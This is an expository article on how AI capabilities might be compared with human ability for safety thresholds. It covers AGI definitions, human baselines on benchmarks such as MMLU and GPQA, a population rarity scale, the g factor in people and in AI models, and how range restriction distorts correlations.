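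Measurement errors matter more when a system has to pass in every faculty. Suppose a system is above the median in all ten faculties, and each measurement has a 90 percent chance of showing this. If the errors are independent, all ten measurements will be right only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A safety trigger that required ten passes would therefore often miss a system that had already reached the threshold.

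It is also hard to test people and AI systems under equal conditions. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system with its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the software around it. But if the system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of how well it searches. At a minimum, they want the people in the sample to have the same tools. Some differences would remain, since a language model receives text directly, while people have to see or hear it first.

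The procedure is still a plan, and the paper illustrates it with hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also call for research on how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work. A regulator would need to know this before basing a rule on the profile.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher bar. It defines AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Marcus, who had criticized Legg's bar as too low, is one of the 33 authors.

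"A Definition of AGI" takes its ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each makes up 10 percent of the score, and a system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI.

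Hendrycks and colleagues award a system points for reaching pass marks, rather than ranking it among people as Burnell and colleagues do. To earn points in biology, for example, a system needs a 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement exam, which American secondary students can take for university credit. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a 5 often corresponds to about the 80th percentile or better among those who take such an exam. These students have chosen an advanced course. If they were the strongest tenth of their age group, the top fifth of them would be the top 2 percent of that group.

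Other requirements are easier to meet. A system gets full marks for science if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, and for writing if it scores 4 out of 6 on essay tasks from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for postgraduate study. Because the pass marks come from so many sources, the share of adults who would score 100 percent is unknown.

Probably few people would score 100 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, and that a college degree alone does not imply such mastery. They also say that it does not represent the combined knowledge of all educated people, so their standard is above the typical human but below that ceiling.

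A total score can hide a serious weakness. In October 2025, "A Definition of AGI" gave GPT-4 a total of 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent, and both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A system could reach 90 percent overall with the same zero, so the paper recommends reporting the score for each domain. The total also depends on which domains are included. Speed makes up a tenth of it, while Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

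### One test, different people

Human scores on a benchmark depend heavily on which people take it. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) recruited workers without specialist training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These workers scored 34.5 percent. The paper estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8 percent.

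The expert figure is an estimate based on the accuracy of people at the 95th percentile of the real exams behind the questions, such as about 87 percent for US medical licensing, and on educated guesses for exams without such data. It describes a composite of specialists, with a strong medical candidate answering the medical questions and a strong law candidate answering the legal ones.

In the same paper, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, so a trigger based on the crowd workers would have fired in 2020. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models scored around 90 percent in about late 2024, so a trigger based on the expert estimate would have fired about four years later.

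GPQA is a harder benchmark of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the original human scores. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65 percent, or 74 percent excluding questions they later recognised as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34 percent, even with an average of more than 30 minutes of unrestricted web access.

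Each question on both tests has four possible answers, so someone who knows nothing and guesses scores about 25 percent. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, the expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Rearranging gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75.

| Test | People | Score | Share of answers known (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Crowd workers | 34.5% | 13% |
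| MMLU | Experts (estimate) | 89.8% | 86% |
| GPQA | Skilled non-experts | 34% | 12% |
| GPQA | Experts in the field | 65% | 53% |

The formula is rough, because people can often rule out one or two answers. Still, it shows that a score means little unless you know which test it comes from. Crowd workers on MMLU and skilled non-experts on GPQA score nearly the same, though the groups and questions are very different. As with the programming test, typical people would do so badly on GPQA that a very weak system could match them. The typical-human standard therefore works only for tasks that ordinary people can do.

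Researchers often use GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-expert reviewers got wrong. Choosing questions this way exaggerates the difference between the two groups. Suppose three people guess every answer on a four-choice test, and the test's makers keep only the questions that at most one of them got right. For any question, the chance that none is right is 27/64, and so is the chance that exactly one is, so on the remaining questions the three average half a correct answer between them, a score of 17 percent. If they guessed again on the same questions, they would average 25 percent. Non-expert reviewers can therefore score below chance on Diamond without being worse than random guessers.

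A fair human baseline for GPQA Diamond needs people who had no part in selecting the questions. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs*. Romero and colleagues put the average expert score at about 70 percent. The best models now score about 95 percent, according to the *GPQA Diamond* page from Vals AI, which no longer runs the test on new models.

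### Committees, best attempts and AI assistants

The measured human level also depends on how researchers combine people's answers. Later models appeared to surpass the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) traces these scores to majority votes among crowd workers, often on small samples of questions. For one task, deciding whether a statement follows from a text, the researchers who measured human performance excluded workers who scored below 65 percent. They then combined five answers to each of 500 questions and reported a human accuracy of 93.6 percent.

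A typical individual could score much lower than a "human" baseline set by majority vote. If five people are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94 percent of the time. A system with 90 percent accuracy would then score below the "human" baseline despite being more accurate than each of the five people.

Using only the best attempt has a similar effect. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan research experiments, at least two of 24 experts attempted each task, and the best result became the expert score. The better of two randomly chosen people is, on average, at the 67th percentile of their group. *TasteVal* also paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. These choices suit a demanding expert baseline, but they would overstate the ability of a typical person.

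Researchers also have to decide whether the people in a baseline may use AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, had two people attempt each task with a flexible four-hour limit. They could use Anthropic's coding assistant with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the AI agent in the comparison. The agent did worse than the stronger person on most tasks, but because people could use Opus 4.8, this result doesn't show how well they would do alone. The experts in *TasteVal* also used Opus 4.8 to write code, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

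Weak human baselines are common. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei, Paskov and colleagues, who found small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and scores reported without uncertainty estimates. Wei and colleagues also published recommendations and a reporting checklist.

A separate checklist covers tests that bear directly on weapons thresholds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state:

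- how many people took part, what qualifications they had, and how the developer recruited them
- what resources they could use during the test
- how their test differed from the one the AI system took
- why the developer summarised their results in a particular way, if it used neither the mean nor the measure it used for the model

Reporting the last item would reveal any use of majority votes or best attempts. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible and provide another reference point. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and found that the companies' practice differed noticeably from its criteria.

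### A scale of rarity

Romero and colleagues want to replace separate baselines with one scale for the whole world. They measure a task's difficulty by how few people could do it:

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

Here *L* is the level, *p* is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and *B* is the base, which sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. If 1 percent of people would succeed and the base is 10, then *L* = −log₁₀(0.01) = 2. At level 3, one person in a thousand would succeed. A task that half the world could do is at level 0.3, and a task that only one person in eight billion could do is at about level 9.9. The typical-human standard is near the bottom of this scale, and the ceiling standard is at the top.

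The scale also shows differences that percentiles compress. The 99th and 99.99th percentiles are less than one percentage point apart, but people who reach the higher one are a hundred times rarer, which puts them two levels higher in base 10.

Finding *p* is difficult because nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues start with real results from five sources, including PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, and UK Biobank, a study of middle-aged and older British adults. They give a language model a question, its answer, a description of the people who took the test, and their success rate. The model estimates how many people worldwide would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

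In one PISA question, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19 percent succeeded. In base 10, the question would be at level 0.72 for those students. If a model estimated that only 5 percent of the world's population would succeed, the question would move to level 1.30.

Romero and colleagues also checked whether existing difficulty ratings matched this scale. A language model had rated each question from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, knowledge and spatial reasoning. For attention, each additional point reduced the estimated share of people who would succeed by a factor of about 17. The factor was about 5 for knowledge and only 1.3 for spatial reasoning, so the same rating corresponded to very different success rates across abilities. They therefore calculated a separate base for each ability. For social reasoning, higher ratings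 went with higher estimated success, probably because they had too few difficult questions.

### How well the extrapolation works

Romero and colleagues tested the method on results they already knew. They gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or students from one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample. A simple alternative is to assume that the full sample has the same success rate as the subgroup.

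On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. The correlations between the models' estimates and the true rates were between 0.92 and 0.98.

The results were much worse on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. The language models' estimates had correlations of 0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted rates, and three of the five models also had larger average errors than those rates.

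The errors also varied by culture. The estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the real results in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but at about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. The models are most reliable for countries that their training data probably cover well, but people building a world scale need the estimates most for populations with little data.

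Even the good ICAR result does not validate the final step, which is estimating humanity's results from a sample. That is harder than estimating a full sample's results from one of its subgroups, because the subgroup is part of the total. Romero and colleagues have no true world rates to check the estimates against, and the estimates differ between language models. On ICAR, DeepSeek's estimates for the world differed from the test-takers' results by 17 percentage points on average, and Grok's by 34. If half the test-takers solved a question, lowering that rate by 17 or 34 points would give world rates of 33 and 16 percent, or levels 0.48 and 0.80.

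The top of the scale is even less certain. Most of the questions come from school tests and short reasoning tests, which contain few items that only one person in 100,000 could answer. The language models' training data may also include published results for some of the questions, which would make the extrapolation look better than it is. For now, the method may help compare ordinary tasks, but it cannot locate the best human performance.

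### Is there a standard human?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined meaning, because people differ in culture, education, development and access to tools, and because there is no agreed set of tasks or way of combining abilities. It adds that even in a representative sample, human ability reflects the environments people have adapted to, so matching it would not prove that a system is general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes a similar point about the phrase "better than the average human", which also leaves open how much access and effort each side gets.

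Romero and colleagues reply that many useful scales rest on convention. The metre began as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and nobody had to prove that this was the only correct length. Researchers could likewise base a scale on the world's population and use it to compare any group of people or AI systems. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that because the world's population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, AI may match it sooner than it would match healthy, educated adults.

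The reply answers part of Majumdar's objection, since a safety trigger needs a clear and repeatable threshold but not a true definition of general intelligence. However, changing the reference population can affect results in ways that changing a unit of length cannot. Converting metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number, so their order stays the same. If the reference population changes from all adults to secondary-school graduates, the median may rise a great deal in mathematics and hardly at all in face recognition, so a system could go from passing both to failing one.

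It therefore matters who chooses the convention and when. Aguilera Briones argues that whether a definition is fit to be a public standard depends partly on who wrote it and who profits from the result. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to measure highly educated people, give them generous time limits and count the best of several attempts, all of which raise the threshold. A regulator could limit this by fixing the population, tasks, tools and scoring method before anyone tests the system.

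## The g factor and whether human ability fits on one scale

A regulator who has fixed the people, the tasks and the scoring method can say where a system falls on each test. To speak of a typical person or the best human mind, the regulator also has to combine the results. That makes sense only if people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so that one scale can rank them. Psychologists have been checking this for more than a century.

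### One factor from six measures

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils at a preparatory school on four sets of school marks, on musical talent, and on the ability to tell apart two nearly identical tones. Every pair of measures correlated positively.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
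| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – | 0.65 |

The loadings in the last column come from factor analysis, a method that grew out of Spearman's work. It looks for one unobserved quantity, here called the g factor, that could account for all 15 correlations. A test's loading is its correlation with that quantity. If two tests have nothing else in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. For Classics and music, the product is 0.96 × 0.65 = 0.62, and Spearman observed 0.63. The largest error is for French and pitch, where the product is 0.59 and the observed correlation is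 0.65. The six loadings therefore reproduce all 15 correlations to within about 0.06.

The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in pupils' scores on that test that the factor accounts for. The share is 92 percent for Classics and 42 percent for music, and it averages 63 percent over the six measures. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most total variation. On Spearman's table, its first component captures 68 percent, which is higher than the factor's 63 percent because the component also includes some of the variation specific to each test. Most of the research on AI systems uses this second method.

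Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all draw on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". His evidence did not fully support this. After he corrected the correlations for measurement error, two of them were 1.01 and 1.04, above the maximum possible value of 1. He attributed the excess to chance.

Later data support the existence of a general factor more than Spearman's claim that it explains everything. *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019) reanalysed 97 samples with 52,340 people from non-industrialised countries. A single factor emerged directly from 71 samples, and 23 of the other 26 produced several factors that themselves reduced to one. The first factor explained 45.9 percent of the variance on average, similar to the figure in Western samples. A single scale therefore captures a considerable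 share of the variation in people's scores but leaves out about half of it.

The British Psychological Society's coverage of this work pointed out that finding a general factor in every dataset doesn't prove it is the same factor each time. There is good evidence that it is the same factor within one population. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95.

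### The layers below g

Spearman had already found an exception to his own rule. After correction, what two Latin exercises had in common correlated at only 0.86 with what two French exercises had in common. The two languages therefore shared 74 percent of their variance (0.86 squared), and the other 26 percent was not shared.

Psychologists went on to find many such clusters. In 1993 John Carroll surveyed the factor-analytic research and arranged the clusters in layers, which became part of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, such as inductive reasoning, and about 16 broad abilities in the middle, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and working memory. The g factor is at the top. Fluid reasoning usually correlates strongly with g, and processing speed less strongly.

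Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten domains equally. Reynolds objects that this treats a slow system and a system unable to store new memories as equally deficient, although the slow system can still learn. Reynolds suggests starting with weights that are based partly on human g loadings and range from 14 percent for reasoning down to 6 percent for speed.

Applying these weights to GPT-5's published profile raises its total from 57 to about 64 percent, even though GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, the weakness that worried Reynolds. The weights give memory storage 7 percent instead of 10, so the zero lowers the total less. This happens because human loadings reflect how an ability varies among people. Nearly everyone can store new memories, so the loadings contain little information about a mind that cannot. Reynolds also proposes separate tests of whether learning lasts.

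### Above the median on everything

We can use realistic correlations to estimate how many people would meet a standard on every faculty at once. Suppose that scores on ten faculties are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a normal curve, and that each pair correlates at 0.5. The first principal component then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55 percent, of the variation, which is within the 40 to 60 percent that Krakauer gives as typical for people.

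Each person's score in a faculty is then the sum of two parts with equal variance: a general part that is the same in all ten faculties, and a specific part that is independent in each. Someone is above the median in a faculty when the general part is larger than the negative of the specific part. To be above the median in all ten, they need a general part larger than all ten of these negatives. The general part and the ten negatives are eleven independent draws from the same normal curve, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and the chance that the general part is largest is 1/11, or about 9 percent. *Angles of orthocentric simplices* (2025) gives a formula that also covers other thresholds and unequal variances.

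About one person in ten would be above the median on all ten faculties, so someone who meets that standard is unusual. The table shows how this share changes with the correlation between faculties, and also gives the share above the 99th percentile on all ten.

| Correlation between faculties | Above the median on all ten | Above the 99th percentile on all ten | People alive who would pass at the 99th |
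|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 in 10²⁰ | None |
| 0.4 | 6% | 1 in 830,000 | About 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 1 in 106,000 | About 76,000 |
| 0.8 | 23% | 1 in 1,700 | About 4.7 million |

If the correlation between abilities falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the share of people above the median in every area drops by a third, but the share above the 99th percentile drops by a factor of eight. Estimating whether one person could meet a very high standard in every area therefore requires precise correlations that also hold far from the average.

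If scores on different tasks correlate at 0.5, the share of people who score above the median on all of *n* tasks is 1/(*n* + 1), so about one person in a thousand would pass on a thousand tasks. Higher correlations slow the decline. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex of a simplex* (2020) shows that for correlations *ρ* above 0.5, the share falls roughly as *n* to the power 1 − 1/*ρ*. At 0.8 that power is −0.25, so cutting the share tenfold takes ten thousand times as many tasks.

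If the typical-human standard required only a median combined score, it would describe someone in the middle of the population. Strong faculties would then make up for weak ones, as they do in g scores.

### A cause or a summary

Many psychologists interpret g as a capacity that each person has in some amount and that makes them better or worse at everything. The correlations between test scores don't alone require this interpretation. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain it. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* similarly argues that factor analysis describes differences between people, while the common interpretation treats the result as something inside each person.

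The oldest rival explanation is the sampling model, which Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, it holds that tests correlate because any two of them share some basic processes. Suppose the mind had 100 independent, equally important processes and each test used a random 50. Two tests would share about 25 processes, so their scores would correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. Ten such tests would produce a strong general factor even though the mind had no general ability. About one person in eleven would still score above the median on all ten, because that fraction depends only on the correlations and the normal distribution of scores.

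In 2016, Kovacs and Conway revised the sampling model into process overlap theory, which distinguishes processes that serve one kind of content, such as words, from executive processes that control attention across many kinds. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that no single process is necessary for every test item, so there is no general ability. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* adds that strength in one executive process cannot make up for weakness in another. Someone who easily loses track of a goal will therefore do badly on many different tests, even with an excellent vocabulary.

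Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third account, mutualism, in 2006. It holds that mental functions start out unrelated and strengthen each other as they develop, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from reading. Mutualism predicts that loadings on g rise during childhood. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) checked this prediction on 17,979 American children tested up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. The loadings ranged from 0.44 to 0.89 but showed no clear trend with age. That counts somewhat against mutualism, though most of this strengthening could have happened before the children started school.

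None of this evidence settles whether g is a cause of people's abilities or only a summary of their test results. This hardly matters for ranking people, since either would work equally well. The difference matters when someone uses g to predict an untested ability or applies it to something other than a person. If g were a single capacity that any intelligent system must have, a high score would suggest broad ability in a machine too. If it arises from processes that human brains happen to share and from the way children grow up, there is no particular reason to expect the same pattern in other systems.

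### Weaker correlations among high scorers

Spearman also noticed that test scores correlated less strongly among typically developing children than among children with special educational needs. Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns. It implies that a single scale describes people less well as ability rises.

*Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017) is the largest collection of evidence, a meta-analysis of 408 studies from a hundred years of research. It found that average correlations and g loadings fell as ability rose. A later systematic review, *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), included only methodologically sound studies, and most of the results agreed. It covered 51 studies with 264,300 participants. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (Breit, Brunner and colleagues,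 2025) analyzed 4,129 people who had taken German versions of the Wechsler intelligence tests. It found the effect at every age, and the effect was particularly large in young adults.

*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes an older study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. The researchers divided the pupils by their verbal reasoning scores and analysed seven other tests. The first component explained 43.6 percent of the variance among low scorers and 36.2 percent among high scorers. If all the correlations within each group were equal, these shares would imply correlations between tests of about 0.34 and 0.26.

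Newer studies add the square of g to the statistical model instead of dividing people into groups. A negative coefficient on that term means that each further step up in g raises the test score by less. Of the 34 such coefficients that Bardach and colleagues estimated, 26 were negative, six were indistinguishable from zero and two were positive. Most were small. In fifth-grade mathematics, the estimates imply that moving from average g to one standard deviation above it raises the expected score by 0.72 standard deviations, and the next step up raises it by only 0.48.

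Some of this may come from the tests. If a test has too few hard questions, the best pupils bunch together near the maximum and the same curve appears. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, used a simulation to show that a false result can also arise when illness, low motivation or trouble with the language lowers some people's scores on every test. This pushes those people into the low-scoring group and makes the scores in that group look more strongly related. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* notes that only a little over half of the studies in an earlier meta-analysis directly confirmed the law, and considers the effect generally weak.

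The most plausible reading is that the effect is real but modest, because the pattern recurs across very different tests and methods, though a shared flaw such as a lack of hard questions could inflate it. Even a modest effect would matter for the ceiling standard, because the table of ten faculties assumed the same correlation for everybody. If the correlation is lower among the most able, fewer people excel at everything, and the best people in each faculty are more often different people. A single scale then describes the highest level of ability less well, and the composite of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart lies even further beyond any individual. However, these studies mostly compare schoolchildren or members of the general public and include very few people at the one-in-a-million level. Selecting people for high scores also lowers correlations by itself.

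Even without diminishing returns, g only loosely predicts how good someone is in any one faculty. If the faculties correlate with one another at 0.5, each has a loading of about 0.71 on g. Among people exactly two standard deviations above average on g, the equivalent of an IQ of 130, only about a fifth would be at least that far above average in a given faculty, and about 2 percent would be below the median.

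### Factors in AI benchmark scores

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Early results conflicted. In 2023, Burnell and his colleagues found three factors in language models' scores: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In a 2024 paper, Ilić and Gignac found one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict partly to test batteries that leave out much of what intelligence involves.

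Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained about 66 percent of the variance in 591 models' scores on 12 benchmarks. They thought "achievement" described it better than "intelligence", because it resembled acquired knowledge and they saw little evidence of fluid reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, using 156 models and 10 benchmarks. It explained 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. By these figures, AI models fit on one scale better than people do.

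But the models in such a sample differ widely in size and age, which can make even unrelated benchmarks correlate. Suppose two benchmarks are unrelated among models of the same generation, where scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points. If older models average 30 on both and newer ones average 80, the benchmarks correlate at 0.96 in a sample with equal numbers of each. Shoe size would correlate with algebra scores in the same way if four-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds were tested together.

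The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories such as mathematics and coding. It warned that these values depend heavily on the range of models tested. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any other test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

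Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also found that the dominant factor in scores from a public leaderboard of open models appeared to stand in for model size, meaning the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model. When Kearns added size to the statistical model as a separate influence on abilities, the dominant factor disappeared. The new statistical model also predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than a method based on principal components.

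Krakauer instead removed the effect of time. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component captured 90 percent of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted the average improvement by release date, the first component still captured 77 percent. Progress over time therefore explains part of the general factor, but models released around the same date also tend to be good or bad at several things at once. Model size could be one reason, since the analysis did not control for it.

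According to Krakauer, the factor is also getting weaker as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92 percent among models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64 percent among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. The second figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer calls the small samples provisional. Krakauer also found that the correlations left after removing the first component averaged −0.24, and took this as a sign of hidden specialisation. This average is weak evidence, because it would be about −1/4 for any set of models. With five benchmarks that contribute almost equally to the component, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, which forces the correlations to average about that value. The pairs of benchmarks that stayed positively correlated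 are more informative. They were hard mathematics with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems with coding.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a second dimension in a larger set of benchmarks, all created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variance, close to the human figure. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which gave the component its name, and the lowest was GPT-5. The result depends somewhat on how Epoch AI estimated missing scores from similar models.

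Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general dimension. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving a model at one thing improves it at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. A benchmark unlike anything in the training data would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what the training data contain.

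In a deep world, a general capability score could work as a safety trigger because it would rise along with dangerous abilities and could give early warning of them. In a contingent world, a developer could train a model heavily in virology and barely change its general score. Since the evidence doesn't settle which world we are in, a rising general score is a good reason to test for specific dangers, but a flat score doesn't justify skipping those tests.

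### What one score reveals about a model

Psychologists can infer a good deal from one test because they know the population a person comes from. If two tests correlate at 0.5, someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the first will, on average, score one standard deviation above average on the second, with about a 12 percent chance of scoring below the median. Psychologists can also assume that a person has the abilities nearly every adult has. For example, someone who wins a mathematics competition can almost certainly remember the day of the competition.

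A model does not belong to that population. Krakauer points out that AI models are not independent draws from a natural group, because each developer builds on earlier models, trains on much the same internet text as its competitors, and optimises for known benchmarks. A correlation across models helps predict which of two models will do better on another test, but it doesn't show how either compares with people. Suppose ten models score from 81 to 90 percent in mathematics and from 1 to 10 percent in remembering new information, in the same order. The two tests correlate perfectly, but the best model could still have a worse memory than every adult. GPT-5 had a similar profile, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories.

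A model may also reach a correct answer in a different way than a person would. According to process overlap theory, a person needs adequate control of attention to solve a hard problem, and that control also helps with many other problems. A model might solve the same problem because its training data contained similar ones. Reynolds gives the example of a model that seems to remember a user's preferences, but only while they are still in its context window, the text it can take in at one time.

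Low scores are just as hard to interpret, and this may be the more serious problem for safety. If scores on a simple puzzle test and a chemistry test correlate at 0.5 among people, only about one in 16,000 people who score two standard deviations below average on the puzzles would be above the 99th percentile in chemistry. An examiner who saw a person fail the puzzles could reasonably stop worrying about that person's chemistry ability, but the same failure by an AI system with uneven abilities would not be reassuring.

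## Range restriction and what elite samples hide

Applying the ceiling standard requires finding out what the best human performance consists of. An obvious way is to study outstanding scientists, engineers or executives and see which test scores go with the greatest success. Because exams, admissions offices and job interviews have already selected these people for ability, ability can look almost irrelevant to their success even if it matters a great deal in the population they came from.

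### How selection shrinks a correlation

A correlation usually shrinks when researchers measure it only among people selected for high scores, or only among people selected for low ones. Psychologists call this range restriction. If someone has selected the group on the ability score alone, the correlation in the group is

*r* = *ρs* / √(1 − *ρ*² + *ρ*²*s*²)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between ability and performance in the whole population, and *s* is the standard deviation of ability in the selected group divided by that in the whole population. The formula assumes that performance rises with ability in a straight line and varies equally around that line at every level of ability.

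Suppose ability and performance correlate at 0.5 in the population, and a researcher studies only the top 1 percent in ability. If IQ is normally distributed, half of this group scores between about 135 and 139, and the standard deviation of the group's scores is only about 0.31 times the population's. The correlation within the group is then 0.5 × 0.31 / √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.31²), or about 0.18. Ability accounts for 25 percent of the variation in performance in the population but only about 3 percent in this group.

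| People studied | Spread of ability (*s*) | A correlation of 0.5 becomes | A correlation of 0.8 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Even mild selection weakens correlations. In an example from *Direct Selection*, leaving out everyone more than half a standard deviation below average lowers *s* to 0.69, which would reduce a correlation of 0.5 to 0.37.

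Ability has the same effect on performance in the selected group as in the population. One more standard deviation of ability still adds half a standard deviation of performance on average. The correlation falls because ability now varies little, while everything else that affects performance varies as much as before.

A low correlation, such as the 0.18 here, can therefore hide large differences in how often people achieve something rare. If we divide the top 1 percent into quarters by ability, the highest quarter averages about 0.73 standard deviations above the lowest. With the same population correlation of 0.5, about 5 percent of the highest quarter would perform at least three standard deviations above the population average, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the lowest quarter.

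### Selection on a mixture of traits

Most universities and employers select people on several traits at once, which causes a separate distortion. If a graduate programme adds up applicants' ability and persistence and admits the top 1 percent, applicants with modest ability need extreme persistence to get in, while very able applicants need less. Even if the two traits are unrelated among applicants, they correlate at −0.82 among the students admitted, and if they correlate at 0.5 among applicants, the correlation among students is still −0.55. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. A professor who knew only these students might wrongly conclude that ability makes people less persistent.

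This kind of selection can also hide the effect of ability on achievement. Suppose the two traits are unrelated among applicants, and later achievement depends equally on both traits and partly on luck, with each trait correlating at 0.5 with achievement. Among the admitted students, ability and achievement correlate at only 0.09, half the correlation found when students are selected on ability alone. The students' ability scores still vary considerably, with *s* at about 0.74, so a researcher who checked the spread might think range restriction was a minor problem.

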